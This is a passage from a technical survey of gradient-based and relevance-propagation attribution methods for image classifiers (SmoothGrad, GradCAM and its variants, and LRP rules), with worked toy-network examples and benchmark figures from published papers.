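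Depth makes this worse. The gradient of a neuron is a sum over all paths from it to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that two inputs share a quarter. Each additional layer then halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. If $L$ layers separate a neuron from the output, the correlation between its gradients on two inputs is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

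Gradients are much more stable in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. With batch normalization, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$. These results are for fully connected networks with random weights, though Balduzzi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in convolutional networks on real images. The formulas suggest that gradients should be steadier for neurons near the output than for pixels, but they don't give the noise level in a trained classifier, because Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to decrease during training.

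SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. For a hidden neuron this gives

$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Judging by eye on 200 random images, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledge that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate.

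The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push some pixels outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to about 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map to these out-of-range samples. Later variants of SmoothGrad include NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) develops a theory of why adding noise smooths gradients.

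SmoothGrad helps much less with saturation and overshoot. Suppose the noise gives $a$ a standard deviation of 0.1 in the two tiny networks. In the first, the noise almost never moves $a$ from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient remains zero. In the second, the average gradient is 0.84, and multiplying it by the activation gives 0.93, although the output is only 0.1.

### Why differentiate the logit?

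One reason for scoring the logit is that a probability also depends on the rival classes. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for a related technique, which generates an image that maximizes a class score, and found that maximizing the probability gave less striking images. For gradients, the derivative of softmax makes the difference precise. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it for any hidden activation, and one can rearrange it as

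$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j} - \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial a_j} \right)$$

When the network is confident, every rival probability $p_k$ is close to zero, so the whole derivative nearly vanishes. This is the usual argument for using logits. The shrinkage affects all neurons on one image alike, though, so the argument is weaker for ranking those neurons than for comparing images.

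The bracket matters more, since it compares the target class with the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for GradCAM heatmaps and argues that the subtraction removes regions that belong to other classes. Suppose the toy network has one other class, whose logit is A − 2.5, or 0.5 on this image. Gradient × activation for the target logit gives A the highest score, 3. But a small increase in A raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ablating A raises the target's probability from 0.82 to 0.92, because the other class's logit falls more than the target's.

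In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) turn this into a general objection. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities. They conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own. That seems too strong, since the gradient still correctly describes how that logit responds, but their argument does rule out reading the score as an effect on the classification.

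Researchers still disagree about which output to use. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but accept logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient methods performed very differently with the two outputs, and that logits were better for locating the relevant region. As a compromise, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 to keep the logits but subtract from each final-layer weight its average over all classes, so that a neuron that supports every class equally scores zero. To explain why the network chose one class over another, one can differentiate the difference between their logits. This removes anything the two classes share, and the gradient doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident.

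## GradCAM: one averaged gradient for each channel

The neurons in a channel share a filter, but each has its own gradient. The same pattern may raise the class score in one part of the image and lower it in another, and noise makes the gradients vary further. GradCAM replaces all the gradients in a channel with their average. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the method in *Grad-CAM* to make heatmaps of the regions that support a class, but computing a heatmap also produces a weight for every channel.

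### From gradients to a heatmap

The user first picks a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Let $a^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The channel's weight is the gradient of the target logit $y_c$, averaged over these positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}$$

GradCAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and applies a ReLU:

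$$L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, a^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This gives a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16. The software rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues call $\alpha_k$ a "neuron importance weight", but it is a sensitivity. If every activation in the channel rises by a small amount $\delta$, the logit changes by about $Z \alpha_k \delta$. A channel that did not fire anywhere can therefore have a large weight. *Score-CAM* (2020) objects to gradient weights for this reason and derives weights from the effect of the image regions where each channel is active. A simpler fix is to multiply the weight by the channel's summed activation, which gives an estimate of its contribution:

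$$R_k = \alpha_k \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}$$

This is also the total amount that channel $k$ adds to the heatmap before the ReLU. In the toy network each channel has only one position, so there is nothing to average. The weights of A, B and C are their gradients, 1, 1 and −1, and their contributions are 3, 1 and −2, the same as gradient × activation.

### Where the score is exact

GradCAM generalizes an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM works only for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by a single linear layer. The logit is then

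$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k \Big( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij} \Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class and $b_c$ is the bias. Changing the order of the sums shows how much each position adds to the logit, and CAM uses $\sum_k w_k a^k_{ij}$ as its heatmap.

To get GradCAM's weights for the same network, differentiate the logit:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

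The gradient is the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it, and $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$. Apart from the ReLU, GradCAM's heatmap is CAM's divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes this constant.

The channel's contribution $R_k$ is then $w_k$ times its mean activation, which is its term in the logit. Since the logit is linear in this layer's activations, setting the channel to zero lowers the logit by exactly $R_k$, whichever other channels are active. The ablation score, the Shapley value and GradCAM's contribution are therefore equal, and the contributions add up to the logit minus the bias.

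This result covers many well-known classifiers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. But the result holds only for the last convolutional layer, and it doesn't hold for VGG-16 or AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers with ReLUs after their convolutional layers.

### What averaging loses

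Outside this special case, the gradient can differ between positions. Suppose a channel has two positions, with activations 4 and 0 and gradients +1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so GradCAM gives the channel a weight of 0. But its summed gradient × activation is 4, because the negative gradient is multiplied by an activation of 0.

The opposite error is possible too. In the second channel below, the network ignores the position where the channel fires most.

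| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Gradients | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| GradCAM weight | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × activation at each position | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| GradCAM contribution | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient × activation at each position | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Summed gradient × activation | 4 | 2 |

The size of the error has a simple formula:

$$\sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}} - R_k = Z \cdot \text{Cov}$$

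where Cov is the covariance between the channel's gradients and its activations over the positions. If the gradients vary but are unrelated to where the channel fires, GradCAM's contribution still matches summed gradient × activation. It goes wrong when the network treats the channel differently in the places where it is active.

Draelos and Carin propose to drop the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

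$$H_{ij} = \sum_k a^k_{ij} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}$$

Each term in HiResCAM's sum $H_{ij}$ is one neuron's gradient × activation. If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without pooling before it, and HiResCAM is used at the last convolutional layer, $H_{ij}$ is exactly what position $(i,j)$ adds to the logit. This is because the gradient of a linear layer is its weights, so the products are the terms that the layer adds up. The HiResCAM paper gives no guarantee for HiResCAM or GradCAM when the network has more layers on top.

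They compared GradCAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photos with outlines of 20 kinds of objects. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because with it the two methods' heatmaps would have been identical. The mean distance between GradCAM's heatmap and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, which follows from the proof.

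GradCAM covered the objects better, with heatmaps that overlapped their outlines by 31.8% in the ResNet, against 29.1% for HiResCAM (the shared area divided by the area covered by either). Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps also judged GradCAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin argue that none of this makes GradCAM the better explanation. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap should highlight the tracks. I find this convincing, but overlap is still used to evaluate heatmaps. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares heatmaps from both methods with outlines of lesions in 49 retinal images.

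A better test uses a network that is known not to use part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network similar to VGG-16 without the connections from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last convolutional layer, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The network still had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% with those connections. They then made 100 images with one animal in the bottom strip and another of the same class above it. On average, the magnitude of GradCAM's heatmap in the strip was 22.7% of the magnitude of the whole heatmap, compared with zero for HiResCAM.

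HiResCAM's heatmaps had a different flaw. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network. The rest of the blank area still affected the network's output, because neurons in the upper rows also respond to pixels some way below their own place on the grid. HiResCAM correctly gives the neurons in the disconnected rows a score of zero, so the flaw doesn't affect its use for scoring neurons, but stretching the grid over the image puts those scores in the wrong place on the heatmap.

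XGradCAM corrects a channel's total while keeping a single weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives its formula, which averages the channel's gradients after weighting each one by its share of the channel's total activation. The two channels in the table then get weights of 1 and 0.5 and contributions of 4 and 2, which match summed gradient × activation. But the heatmap for the second channel is still brightest at the position that doesn't affect the network's output, because a single weight scales every position in a feature map equally.

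*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that a single weight discards the distribution of relevance within the channel, rather than noise. That is true of the examples above, but probably too strong as a general claim, given how noisy gradients can be. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* defends averaging on the grounds that the activations preserve the layout of the image more reliably than the gradients do.

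### Ablation-CAM: measuring the weight

Averaging does nothing about saturation either, since the average of near-zero gradients is also near zero. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, therefore ablate each channel, replacing its feature map with zeros, and use the relative fall in the logit as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{abl}} = \frac{y_c - y_c^{(-k)}}{y_c}$$

Here $y_c^{(-k)}$ is the logit without channel $k$. The rest of the method is the same as GradCAM. For the toy network, the weights are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C.

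The numerator is the channel's ablation score, so it already reflects how strongly the channel fired. To rank channels, one should use it without multiplying by the activation, as one would with GradCAM's weight. Ablation-CAM multiplies by the feature map to make its heatmap, which further emphasizes strongly active channels. Dividing by $y_c$ preserves the ranking if the logit is positive but reverses every sign if it is negative.

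Desai and Ramaswamy tested the heatmaps on ImageNet by keeping only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and measuring how much the network's confidence fell, with a smaller fall indicating a better heatmap.

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.4% | 80.7% |

The methods are almost tied on ResNet-50, where the gradient already gives each channel's exact effect. Ablation-CAM has a clearer advantage on the two networks with several fully connected layers, as one would expect if saturation is part of the problem. But the advantage is only four or five percentage points, and Ablation-CAM has to run the upper layers an extra time for every channel. It also still uses one weight per channel, and in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, 21.0% of its heatmap's magnitude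 was in the invisible strip, hardly less than for GradCAM.

A method can score well on tests of this kind by leaving more of the image visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) includes a deliberately uninformative method called Fake-CAM, which reduced VGG-16's confidence by only 0.15%, compared with 66.42% for GradCAM. Desai and Ramaswamy avoided this problem by keeping the same number of pixels for each method. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a variant that builds its weights from positive gradients only, had reported better results than GradCAM. In their test, with 30% of the pixels kept, its confidence drop on VGG-16 was 60.0%, much worse than GradCAM's, although it remained slightly better than GradCAM on AlexNet.

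### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to class-specific features, such as object parts, and still preserve their location. When they applied GradCAM to earlier layers of VGG-16, the heatmaps located the object less and less accurately. They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of early neurons, which respond to local features that matter mainly to the next layer.

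Averaging is probably another reason. An early channel might detect stripes, which support "zebra" on an animal's back but not on a deckchair, yet GradCAM gives the channel the same weight in both places. Even in a network with global average pooling, all positions are guaranteed to have the same gradient only in the layer just before the pooling. Adding up gradient × activation over a channel's neurons is therefore a safer way to score channels in early layers, although noise and saturation can still distort the sum.

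The weights $\alpha_k$ are also hard to compare between layers, because averaging divides the total gradient by the number of positions. A 14 × 14 layer has 196 positions and a 7 × 7 layer has 49, so the same total gradient gives a weight four times as large in the smaller layer. The contributions $R_k$ don't have this problem.

GradCAM requires more choices for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of using convolutions throughout, so the name can refer to several methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes several places within a layer to take the features from. One can also average the gradients over all patches or use only those of the extra token that collects information for the classification.

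### What the final ReLU hides

GradCAM's last step, a ReLU, sets every negative position in the heatmap to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that such positions probably belong to other classes. In their test of how well the heatmaps locate objects, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. But taking the absolute value of each gradient gave an error of 58.19%, slightly lower than standard GradCAM's, even though this mixes evidence for and against the class. They point out that most ImageNet photos contain only one class, so the test is weak evidence of whether a heatmap can distinguish between classes.

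The ReLU removes information that is useful for scoring channels, because it hides regions where the evidence against the class is stronger than the evidence for it. Evidence against the class can disappear even where the total is positive, since GradCAM adds up the channels first. The toy network's heatmap has a single cell with a value of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, which doesn't show that C counted against the class. The signed contributions $R_k$ keep this information. Selvaraju and colleagues also suggest a second heatmap with the sign of the gradients reversed, which highlights the regions that lower the class score. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" may highlight the dog.

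Rescaling the heatmap also hides the strength of the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photo of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 was almost certain it showed an airliner. The probability of "tiger cat" was about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but GradCAM's heatmap for that class still highlighted the cat. They describe this as robustness, but it also means that a heatmap can look convincing for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

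### Testing the channel weights

Most evaluations of GradCAM test its heatmaps, so they test the channel weights only indirectly. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. This is weak, though higher than the correlations for the three other methods, which ranged from 0.168 to 0.220.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a more direct comparison by replacing the channel weights with random numbers between −1 and 1. It measures how much the network's confidence falls when its input is mainly the highlighted regions, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For ResNet-50, the average drop was 13.84% with GradCAM's weights and 67.35% with random ones, so GradCAM's weights do carry information. However, Grad-CAM++ scored 14.27%, and a new method that also uses second derivatives scored 13.85%.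 The test therefore distinguishes these methods from random weighting, but barely from one another. All these figures are for the layer before global average pooling, where GradCAM should work best.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests heatmaps, including GradCAM's, by switching off channels that support the original prediction and then measuring how well the pixels that a heatmap ranks highly can restore the class score. Switching off these channels substantially lowers the results of the standard methods, whereas switching off the same number of random channels leaves them at about 99.5% of their original level. The pixels that these heatmaps select therefore seem to act through channels that the network normally relies on. But the channels were chosen by their measured effect, so the test doesn't show whether GradCAM's weights would have found them.

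*DD-CAM* (2026) argues against weighting every channel, because summing them all can produce cluttered heatmaps. It searches instead for a minimal set of channels that preserves the prediction, meaning that removing any member would change it. There can be more than one such set. If the strongest rival class in the toy example has a fixed logit of 0.5, either A or B alone preserves the label. With only A active, $h_1$ is 3 but $h_2$ rises to 1, so the logit is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. With only B active, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ stays at 0, so the logit is again 1. A search that stops at the first minimal set would report only one of these channels.

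## Layer-wise relevance propagation: sharing the score out backwards

Ablation measures how the logit changes when a neuron is switched off, and gradient × activation estimates that change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the logit the network produced and divides it among the neurons. Bach and colleagues developed LRP to make pixel heatmaps, but it works backwards through every hidden layer, so each hidden neuron gets a score before any pixel does. Anyone who only wants neuron scores can stop at the layer of interest.

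### The backward pass

The target logit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, and the other logits start with zero. LRP then works down one layer at a time. Suppose that neuron $k$ already has a relevance $R_k$. During the forward pass, each neuron $j$ in the layer below contributed its activation times a weight to the sum inside $k$:

$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$$

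The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives neuron $j$ the same share of $R_k$ as it had of this sum. Since $j$ usually feeds many neurons, its relevance is the total of what it receives from all of them:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k} R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

If every neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received, the total relevance is the same in each layer. This is called the conservation property. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

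These formulas contain no derivatives. The ReLU affects a neuron's activation and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above, but the formulas divide that relevance among the neuron's inputs using only the sum before the ReLU. Bach and colleagues point out that LRP therefore also works with activation functions that have no derivative.

In the toy network, $y = 2$. The neuron $h_1$ contributed 2 to this and $h_2$ contributed 0, so they get relevances of 2 and 0. The sum inside $h_1$ was 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so A, B and C get 3/2, 1/2 and −1 times the relevance of $h_1$, or 3, 1 and −2. C's score is negative because C reduced the sum. Gradient × activation gives the same scores here, and the two methods agree in ReLU networks generally.

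### Silent neurons pass nothing down

Because $h_2$ is 0, it has no relevance to divide between B and C. But B and C keep it at 0, and without them $h_2$ would be 1 and would lower the logit by 2. B and C each received a Shapley value of 1 for this effect, but LRP-0 and its usual alternatives assign them no relevance, because these rules all divide relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed.

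LRP-0 does credit B and C when they only partially suppress $h_2$. Suppose A is 3 and B and C are both 0.49. The sum inside $h_2$ is then 0.02, so $h_2$ gets a relevance of −0.04. LRP-0 divides this into 0.98 each for B and C and −2 for the bias. If B and C rise to 0.50, they suppress $h_2$ completely and their scores drop from 0.98 to 0, although the logit only rises from 2.96 to 3.

Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 scores can jump like this when a ReLU switches on or off. The size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel inside the neuron, so a tiny change to the image can cause a large jump. They tested this on VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photos. The LRP-0 heatmaps changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for three other LRP rules.

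### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

LRP-0 is one of a family of propagation rules. In the table, a superscript + or − means that we keep only the positive or negative part. The terms $z_k^+$ and $z_k^-$ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions to neuron $k$, including its bias.

| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that neuron $j$ gets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
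| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{z_k}$ | Follow the contributions exactly |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_k)}$ | Damp neurons whose inputs nearly cancel |
| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+}$ | Favour positive contributions |
| LRP-αβ | $\alpha \dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{z_k^+} - \beta \dfrac{z_{jk}^-}{z_k^-}$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ | Fix how much goes to each sign |
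| z⁺ | $\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{z_k^+}$ | Ignore negative contributions |

The z⁺ rule is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1, so the rule written as "α = 2, β = 1" in some papers is "α = 2, β = −1" in their notation.

For the toy network, the rules give the following scores. All of them use LRP-0 for the step from $y$ to $h_1$.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
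| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in y when ablated | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

LRP-ε multiplies all three scores by 2/2.5, and the missing 0.4 goes to no neuron. The scores shrink much more when the contributions nearly cancel. If C were 3.99, the sum inside $h_1$, and therefore the logit, would be only 0.01. LRP-0 would give scores of 3, 1 and −3.99, while LRP-ε would give about 0.06, 0.02 and −0.08. The LRP-ε score is closer to the effect of ablation for A, since ablating A would lower the logit by only 0.01, but much further from it for C, since ablating C would raise the logit by 3.99.

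The right size for ε also depends on the scale of the network's internal sums. Doubling the weights into $h_1$ and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but LRP-ε then loses 0.22 instead of 0.4. The other rules in the table use only ratios of contributions, so they don't have this problem.

LRP-γ increases each positive weight by γ times its value before dividing. As γ grows, C's score shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches z⁺. Deep Taylor Decomposition provides a justification for the z⁺ rule, but z⁺ can't show that a neuron counted against the class.

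The z⁺ rule can even get the sign wrong. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-αβ assumes positive activations, so a negative logit can reverse the sign of every score. Suppose that A is 0.5 and that B and C are zero, so $h_1$ is 0.5, $h_2$ is 1 and the logit is −1.5. The z⁺ rule passes the whole −1.5 to $h_1$, the only positive contributor, and from there to A, even though A raised the logit from −2 to −1.5. LRP-0 correctly gives A 0.5 and assigns −2 to the bias of $h_2$.

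With α = 2 and β = 1, LRP-αβ divides the relevance of $h_1$ into 3, 1 and −2, as LRP-0 does, because the positive contributions to $h_1$ add up to 4, twice the net sum. Gibaru and Nyiri show that LRP-0 is a version of LRP-αβ in which α equals $z_k^+/z_k$ and so varies from neuron to neuron. This ratio can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel (400 in the example with C at 3.99), whereas LRP-αβ keeps α fixed.

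### Biases, pooling, normalization and skip connections

A bias receives a share of the relevance, like an input whose activation is always 1. It keeps this share, so the relevance of the neurons below adds up to a different total. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share among the neuron's inputs. This restores the total but can produce strange scores. When A, B and C are all zero, the toy network's logit of −2 comes entirely from the bias of $h_2$. Dividing it equally between the inputs of $h_2$ would give B and C a score of −1 each, although neither fired.

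In a deep network, the biases can absorb most of the logit. Gibaru and Nyiri used LRP-0 to propagate relevance through VGG-16 back to the pixels of 200 photos, and found that the biases absorbed 92% of the logit on average. With the z⁺ rule, the biases absorbed 16%. The share should be smaller when relevance is propagated only to a layer near the output, because there are fewer biases in between.

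In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend giving all the relevance in a max-pooling window to the neuron with the highest activation. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply and each neuron gets a share in proportion to its activation.

Before applying LRP, one merges each batch normalization layer into the weights and biases of the neighbouring layer, so that only ordinary layers remain. This doesn't change the network's output, because the normalization constants are fixed once training is over.

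A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, and LRP can treat this addition as a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the block contributes −1, the sum is 2, and LRP-0 sends 3/2 of the relevance along the skip connection and −1/2 of it through the block.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. LRP-0 has the same noise problem as gradients when it is used throughout a deep network. Using LRP-αβ throughout gives smoother heatmaps, but they look much the same for every class. Researchers therefore began to combine rules. A typical combination uses LRP-ε with a small ε for the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*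 uses LRP-ε (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers to explain tissue classifiers. Some researchers also use a "flat" rule for the first layer, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether such combinations help. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 photos from PASCAL VOC 2007 and the deeper VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Both datasets have boxes drawn around the objects. For each heatmap, they calculated the share of the positive relevance that fell inside the box for the correct class. "Small" in the table means the box covers at most a quarter of the image.

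| | VOC, small | VOC, all | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 10% | 32% | 13% | 55% |
| LRP-0 throughout | 24% | 48% | 24% | 63% |
| z⁺ throughout | 16% | 40% | 31% | 70% |
| LRP-ε, then z⁺ | 31% | 54% | 35% | 69% |
| LRP-ε, then LRP-αβ (α = 2), then flat | 31% | 53% | 40% | 71% |

The combinations did best on small objects, whose boxes are hardest to hit by accident. They also had a clear advantage on PASCAL VOC, where a photo often contains several classes and z⁺ tends to highlight all of them. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet as a whole. The combination with z⁺ did slightly worse than z⁺ alone, and the best combination beat z⁺ alone by only about one percentage point.

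A heatmap should be expected to fall inside the object's bounding box only if the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues assumed that it does, and tested this by replacing either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. The logit fell more sharply when they replaced the object, which supports their assumption on average, though not for every photo.

The results are less informative about hidden neurons than about pixels, because a neuron's score depends only on the rules used above it. In VGG-16, only pooling and fully connected layers lie above the last convolutional layer, so both combinations in the table give its neurons the same scores if ε is the same. With a small ε, these scores are close to gradient × activation. The choice between z⁺, LRP-αβ and the flat rule affects only the scores in lower layers.

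Samek and colleagues match the rule to the behaviour of the layer. They recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top of the network, and LRP-ε for the fully connected layers and the highest convolutional ones. For lower layers they prefer LRP-γ or LRP-αβ, which favour positive contributions, because they argue that it is often impractical to work out the positive or negative effect of each pixel. This argument is weaker when scoring neurons near the output, where gradients are steadier and the sign of a score is useful. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest trying z⁺ in every hidden layer first. They note that it tends to be too unselective for typical image classifiers but has worked very well for choosing which parts of a network to prune.

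### What conservation guarantees

Because LRP conserves relevance, its scores are in units of the logit. If a channel scores 0.5 and the logit is 2, the channel has a quarter of the total relevance, and shares in different layers are fractions of the same total. If the network has biases, this is true only when the relevance they absorb is included.

Conservation doesn't make the individual scores correct. In the toy network, LRP-γ gives C a score of

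$$R_C = \frac{-2}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

By choosing γ, one can give C any score from −2 to just below 0, while the three scores always add up to 2.

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and noted that one could add more. For instance, when a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum, an input that contributed more to the sum should not receive less relevance than one that made a smaller positive contribution. This rules out some absurd ways of dividing relevance, but every row of LRP scores in the toy table satisfies it.

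Gibaru and Nyiri state the choice more precisely by starting from a set of target proportions at each neuron, such as the signed contributions for LRP-0 or only the positive contributions for z⁺. They prove that exactly one way of dividing the score conserves its total and matches these proportions everywhere. This gives the familiar rules a common mathematical basis, but they note that the theorem does not determine which proportions are right or guarantee that the resulting scores are faithful.

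Their experiments on VGG-16 show how much the choice matters. They blurred each of 200 photos patch by patch, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant. If the heatmap is good, the logit should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Their faithfulness score is the area between the two logit curves.

| | Logit absorbed by biases | Faithfulness score |
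|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0.431 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 (corrected version) | 32% | 0.431 |
| Sinkhorn relevance propagation | 9% | 0.329 |
| Random heatmap | – | −0.001 |

All four methods conserved the logit almost perfectly once the biases were included, yet one scored eight times as high as another. Conservation therefore doesn't make a heatmap faithful. Keeping relevance away from the biases isn't enough either, since the method that lost the least to them came third. LRP-0 did badly partly because its positive and negative pixel scores largely cancel within each patch, so this result doesn't show that its scores for neurons near the output are equally poor.

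Sinkhorn relevance propagation, a new method from the same paper, adjusts the division of relevance in all layers together. It took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z⁺. Its scores also change when one rescales a hidden neuron without changing what the network computes, which is a serious drawback for ranking neurons.

### When hidden values can be negative

LRP-αβ can break conservation even without biases, because conservation requires every neuron to have both positive and negative contributions. In the toy network, $y$ receives only a positive contribution, from $h_1$. Using α = 2 and β = 1 for this step too gives $h_1$ a score of 2 × 2 = 4, and no negative contributor receives the balancing −2. A, B and C then score 6, 2 and −4, which adds up to twice the logit.

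The z⁺ rule has the opposite problem, since relevance disappears at a neuron that has only negative inputs. This hardly matters in an ordinary ReLU network, where such a neuron outputs zero and has no relevance to lose, unless its bias keeps it active. But many newer networks don't apply a ReLU after every sum. ConvNeXt-Tiny, for example, uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through, and its skip connections can also produce negative sums. If the two inputs to such a sum are −1 and −3, there is no positive contribution to receive the relevance, so the z⁺ rule drops it.

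Gibaru and Nyiri found that z⁺ lost a median of 45% of the logit in this way on 200 photos. When a neuron's inputs all have the same sign, their corrected rule, LRPN, divides the neuron's relevance among all of them. If the relevance is 2, inputs of −1 and −3 receive 0.5 and 1.5. The correction also restores the scores 3, 1 and −2 in the toy example above.

LRPN also allows α and β to vary between neurons. In one version, α is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so strongly active neurons send more of their relevance to their positive inputs. This version had the highest faithfulness score on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.249, a modest improvement on the corrected z⁺ rule's 0.216. On VGG-16 it did slightly worse than ordinary z⁺ (0.419 against 0.431).

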